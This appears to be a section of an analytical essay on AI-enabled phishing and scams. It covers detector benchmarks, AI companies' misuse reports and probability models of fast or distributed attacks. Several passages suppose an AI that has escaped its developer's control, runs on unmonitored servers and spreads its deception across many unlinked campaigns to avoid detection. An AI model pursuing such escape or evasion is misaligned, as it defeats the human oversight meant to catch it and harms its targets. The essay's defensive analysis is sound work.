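To test the program, the researchers had a language model write 14,672 spear phishing emails to 681 real academics, based on the academics' public profiles. They never sent the emails. They measured false alarms on a separate set of 2,103 legitimate emails.

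| Detector | AI spear phishing caught | Honest emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 86.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted to look for phishing (ChatSpamDetector) | 76.0% | 9.9% |
| Best-scoring older machine-learning method (HelpHed) | 96.3% | 14.6% |
| Rspamd | 0.29% | 3.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 0.15% | 0.8% |

The last two are widely used spam filters, and they missed almost everything. Since nobody had sent the emails, the filters had no sender reputation or user reports to use. The test therefore measured only how well each detector classifies a single email, without anything a provider learns by comparing many.

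The test also suited PiMRef because every email in it impersonated a real organization. The researchers had removed 5,758 others that named nonexistent organizations. PiMRef finds no mismatch if the sender's company is invented or if the email comes from a stolen account at the organization it names. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, PiMRef scored only 0.08 on both human-written and AI-written email. Many of those emails may have lacked a clear claim to check. In one collection that Liu and colleagues used, only 2,529 of 8,308 emails impersonated a real organization.

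PiMRef did better in a small field trial. Three volunteers ran it on their own mail, to which the researchers had added 87 simulated spear phishing emails. It caught all 87, while the university's filter caught three. The published precision implies about ten false alarms in more than 9,000 legitimate emails. But the volunteers reported only six real phishing emails in that time, so without the simulated emails, most of the alarms would have been false even if PiMRef had caught all six.

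On a larger set of 90,155 honest emails, PiMRef raised 250 false alarms, or 0.28%. At that rate, an organization whose 1,000 employees each receive 50 emails a day would get about 140 false alarms daily. Most of the 250 came from a few legitimate mailing services, and exempting the ten most frequent senders would have removed 216 of them. That would leave the organization about 19 a day, which a security team could check.

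PiMRef consistently misses emails that make no checkable claim and catches those that do, so sending more of the emails it catches would not help an attacker. Sending more would help if a filter's misses were random. An attacker could then make up for a filter that catches 86% of tailored emails by sending about seven times as many.

### General-purpose models as filters

Organizations can also ask a general-purpose model to judge their email. Heiding and colleagues, whose filter caught 97% of a few hundred phishing emails, found that models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported that they detected phishing well without special training, but that the results depended on whether they also received information such as the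 sender's details. The models had trouble telling spam from wanted email, which people often disagree about too.

Telephone scams are harder to detect because the software has to reach a verdict while the victim is still talking. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on 571 Korean scam calls in which criminals posed as prosecutors. For comparison, it used conversations in which a real police officer summons someone. The best model was right 98% of the time. Three commercial models without this training, all of them now old, were right 67% to 90% of the time but hardly ever missed a scam.

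The commercial models also raised many false alarms. The researchers report an average false positive figure of 0.24, but this appears to be a share of all the test conversations, about half of which were honest. If so, the commercial models flagged nearly half of the honest calls on average, while the trained model flagged about 2%. For someone who takes five calls a day, the trained model would give a false warning every ten days, and the commercial models would give more than two a day. Ordinary calls should cause fewer false alarms than a police summons, which sounds a lot like the scam.

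Kim and colleagues also played a scripted scam call to 98 people, all of whom knew beforehand that the caller might be a scammer. When the caller asked for financial information, listeners who got no warning rated their suspicion at 5.2 on average, compared with 6.0 for those who got a single warning and 6.3 for those who got running warnings from the model. A warning helped, but running warnings added little to a single one.

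The claim that AI helps defenders is based on measurements, but most of them come from small or artificial datasets. No public trial seems to have tested whether a frontier model from late 2026 can write pretexts that get past a filter run by another such model.

### What AI companies see

A company that runs a model for its customers can look for signs of fraud in their requests, which email providers can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a network, probably in Cambodia, running a fake dating service aimed at young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to the messaging app Telegram. Staff using ChatGPT then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks".

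The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims, with an estimate of how much they could take from each in a final payment. The reports suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this. By the time of the ban, the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police, so their stories had little in common, but they used similar methods across the network, building false identities and forging documents to support them. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp and then passed further information to other companies. Like the dating service, the network may have dealt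 with hundreds of targets, far fewer than the millions in the scaling argument.

These reports cover only the misuse that the companies caught, and nobody knows what share of all misuse that is. The companies may also see only part of an operation they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that attackers increasingly use several companies' models, so the request that would reveal the scheme may go to a competitor.

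An attacker who runs a model on his own computers escapes this oversight. Chen and colleagues point out that screening requests for malicious intent works only when the provider can see the requests. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system ran on a local model and kept working.

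Phishing needs even less, since the models that wrote the Braunschweig emails fit on a single graphics card. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would presumably run on servers the developer couldn't monitor. AI companies' oversight can catch careless criminals, but defenses against these attackers have to work where the messages arrive, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

### Could a fast attack win before defenders react?

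Earlier countermeasures worked at very different speeds. Blocklists caught most Storm computers within hours, while the auto-warranty robocalls went on for about four years. A defense that takes a week would come too late against an AI that could do everything it needed in one afternoon.

Anthropic gives the best evidence that AI helps attackers adapt to defenses faster. It describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognized its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until it went undetected. The group also used AI to register domains, set up servers and send phishing emails. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

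Intruders also move quickly once they are inside. In one criminal case in the same report, an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a warning the next morning would have come too late.

These cases involve malicious software and stolen credentials. Nobody has published a test of a sudden burst of tailored pretexts against working defenses, so the claim that it would get past them is still based on models and conjecture.

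Mail providers commonly slow bursts of email by throttling, which means limiting how much they accept at first from a sender with no history. An attacker who wants to send a million emails in an hour therefore needs many established senders, which are among the scarcer items in the table of traces. Published figures on how strict these limits are seem to be lacking.

The other limit is the time people take to open their email, because a provider can remove unread copies after the first report.

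How much this helps depends on the size of the burst. The table assumes that the messages would compromise one recipient in 1,000 if nobody removed them. The left column gives the share of those recipients who act before the provider removes the remaining messages.

| Victims who act before removal | Chance of a compromise, 1,000 messages | Chance of a compromise, 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| All (no removal) | 63% | 99.995% |
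| 50% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A defender who responds before 90% of the victims act cuts the chance of a compromise from 1,000 messages from 63% to 9.5%. The same response to 10,000 messages still leaves the attacker with a better than even chance. In this model, then, the worry about speed is justified if the attacker has thousands of useful people to write to and needs only one of them. However, adding two layers of defense that each fail one time in ten would cut the original 63% chance to 1%.

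Phone calls favor a fast attacker more than email does, because a provider can delete an unread email but can't undo a finished conversation. The auto-warranty network averaged roughly 55 million calls a day, and an AI that could hold conversations at even a small fraction of that rate would finish long before a traceback began. It would still need carriers to accept the calls and people to answer them, and most Americans say they don't answer unknown numbers.

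Some deceptions can't be rushed. Romance-baiting takes weeks because the victim has to come to trust the scammer, and more computing power doesn't speed that up. Defenders can also add delays. If a hospital makes every newly registered login device wait a day before it can export patient records, an attacker who fools the help desk in five minutes still has to stay unnoticed for a day. The delay is somewhat inconvenient for the hospital, but it works no matter how fast the attacker is.

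### An attacker who needs only one foothold

The countermeasures against spam worked partly by making it less profitable. A pharmacy can't pay its spammers if it loses the bank that processes its sales, but this wouldn't stop a spy, who isn't selling anything. He can write to three people, wait a month and write to three more. At that volume, he will probably never write to a spam trap or send a message that matches the fingerprint of known spam.

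Espionage cases indicate that AI helps with small, patient deceptions as well as mass ones. The Russian group that Anthropic describes targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly connected with Ukraine, and took email from at least eight of them in one campaign. Another operation in the report used Claude to recruit people in Syria on behalf of an actor based in China who spoke no Arabic. Claude translated replies as they came in and advised on how convincing the deception was, though it refused several of the worst requests.

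Both cases show that an attacker can succeed without a mass mailing. They don't show what an AI could do alone, because people chose the targets in both cases and the Russian group already had custom tools and experienced operators.

Even a small campaign can be detected. OpenAI found that the users of a handful of ChatGPT accounts were writing emails to US state officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consulting firm called Nimbus Hub, offering well-paid advisory work. The firm claimed to be in Hong Kong, but the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland and were mostly active during mainland office hours. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had replied, and couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails. It could notice such a small effort because the users were working on its own service, and it would not have had that evidence if they had run a model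 locally.

An attacker who sends only a few messages can't rely on volume to make up for a low success rate. He has to be far more persuasive, as Bostrom's AI would be. Some defenses, such as passkeys and PiMRef, also work just as well against one message as against a million.

### Many small efforts

An AI could try to operate at scale without being detected by running many small campaigns that defenders can't link. In the illustrative model of alarms, 100 unlinked campaigns had an 85% chance of at least one success, compared with 1.9% for a single campaign. This is the most serious form of the objection from motive, but it rests entirely on models and conjecture. No one has publicly documented an AI running such a set of campaigns.

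To keep 100 campaigns separate, the AI would need 100 sets of every linkable trace in the table. It would also have to coordinate the campaigns, which can leave records. OpenAI describes a Chinese effort to silence critics that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. The operators also used models on their own machines. OpenAI learned much of this from one person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports about the work.

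Copies of one AI might not need status reports, or might not show them to an outside company, but they might resemble one another in ways that a few hundred people would not. Liu and colleagues sorted their 14,672 AI-written emails by the activity each one offered and got 500 groups, or about 29 emails per group. A more capable model would probably produce more variety. It is an open question whether defenders could recognize the same model behind separate campaigns, and honest users of that model would produce similar text.

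Even partial linking would help. If defenders could sort the 100 campaigns into ten groups, so that an alarm in one campaign stopped the other nine in its group, the attacker's chance would fall from 85% to about 17%. Defenders would have to share information across organizations, because each campaign might touch only one company, phone carrier or AI service. The lead from WhatsApp that exposed the Cambodian scam network came from such sharing, but it involved two large companies with full-time abuse investigators, whereas a hospital that receives one suspicious email may have nobody to compare it with.
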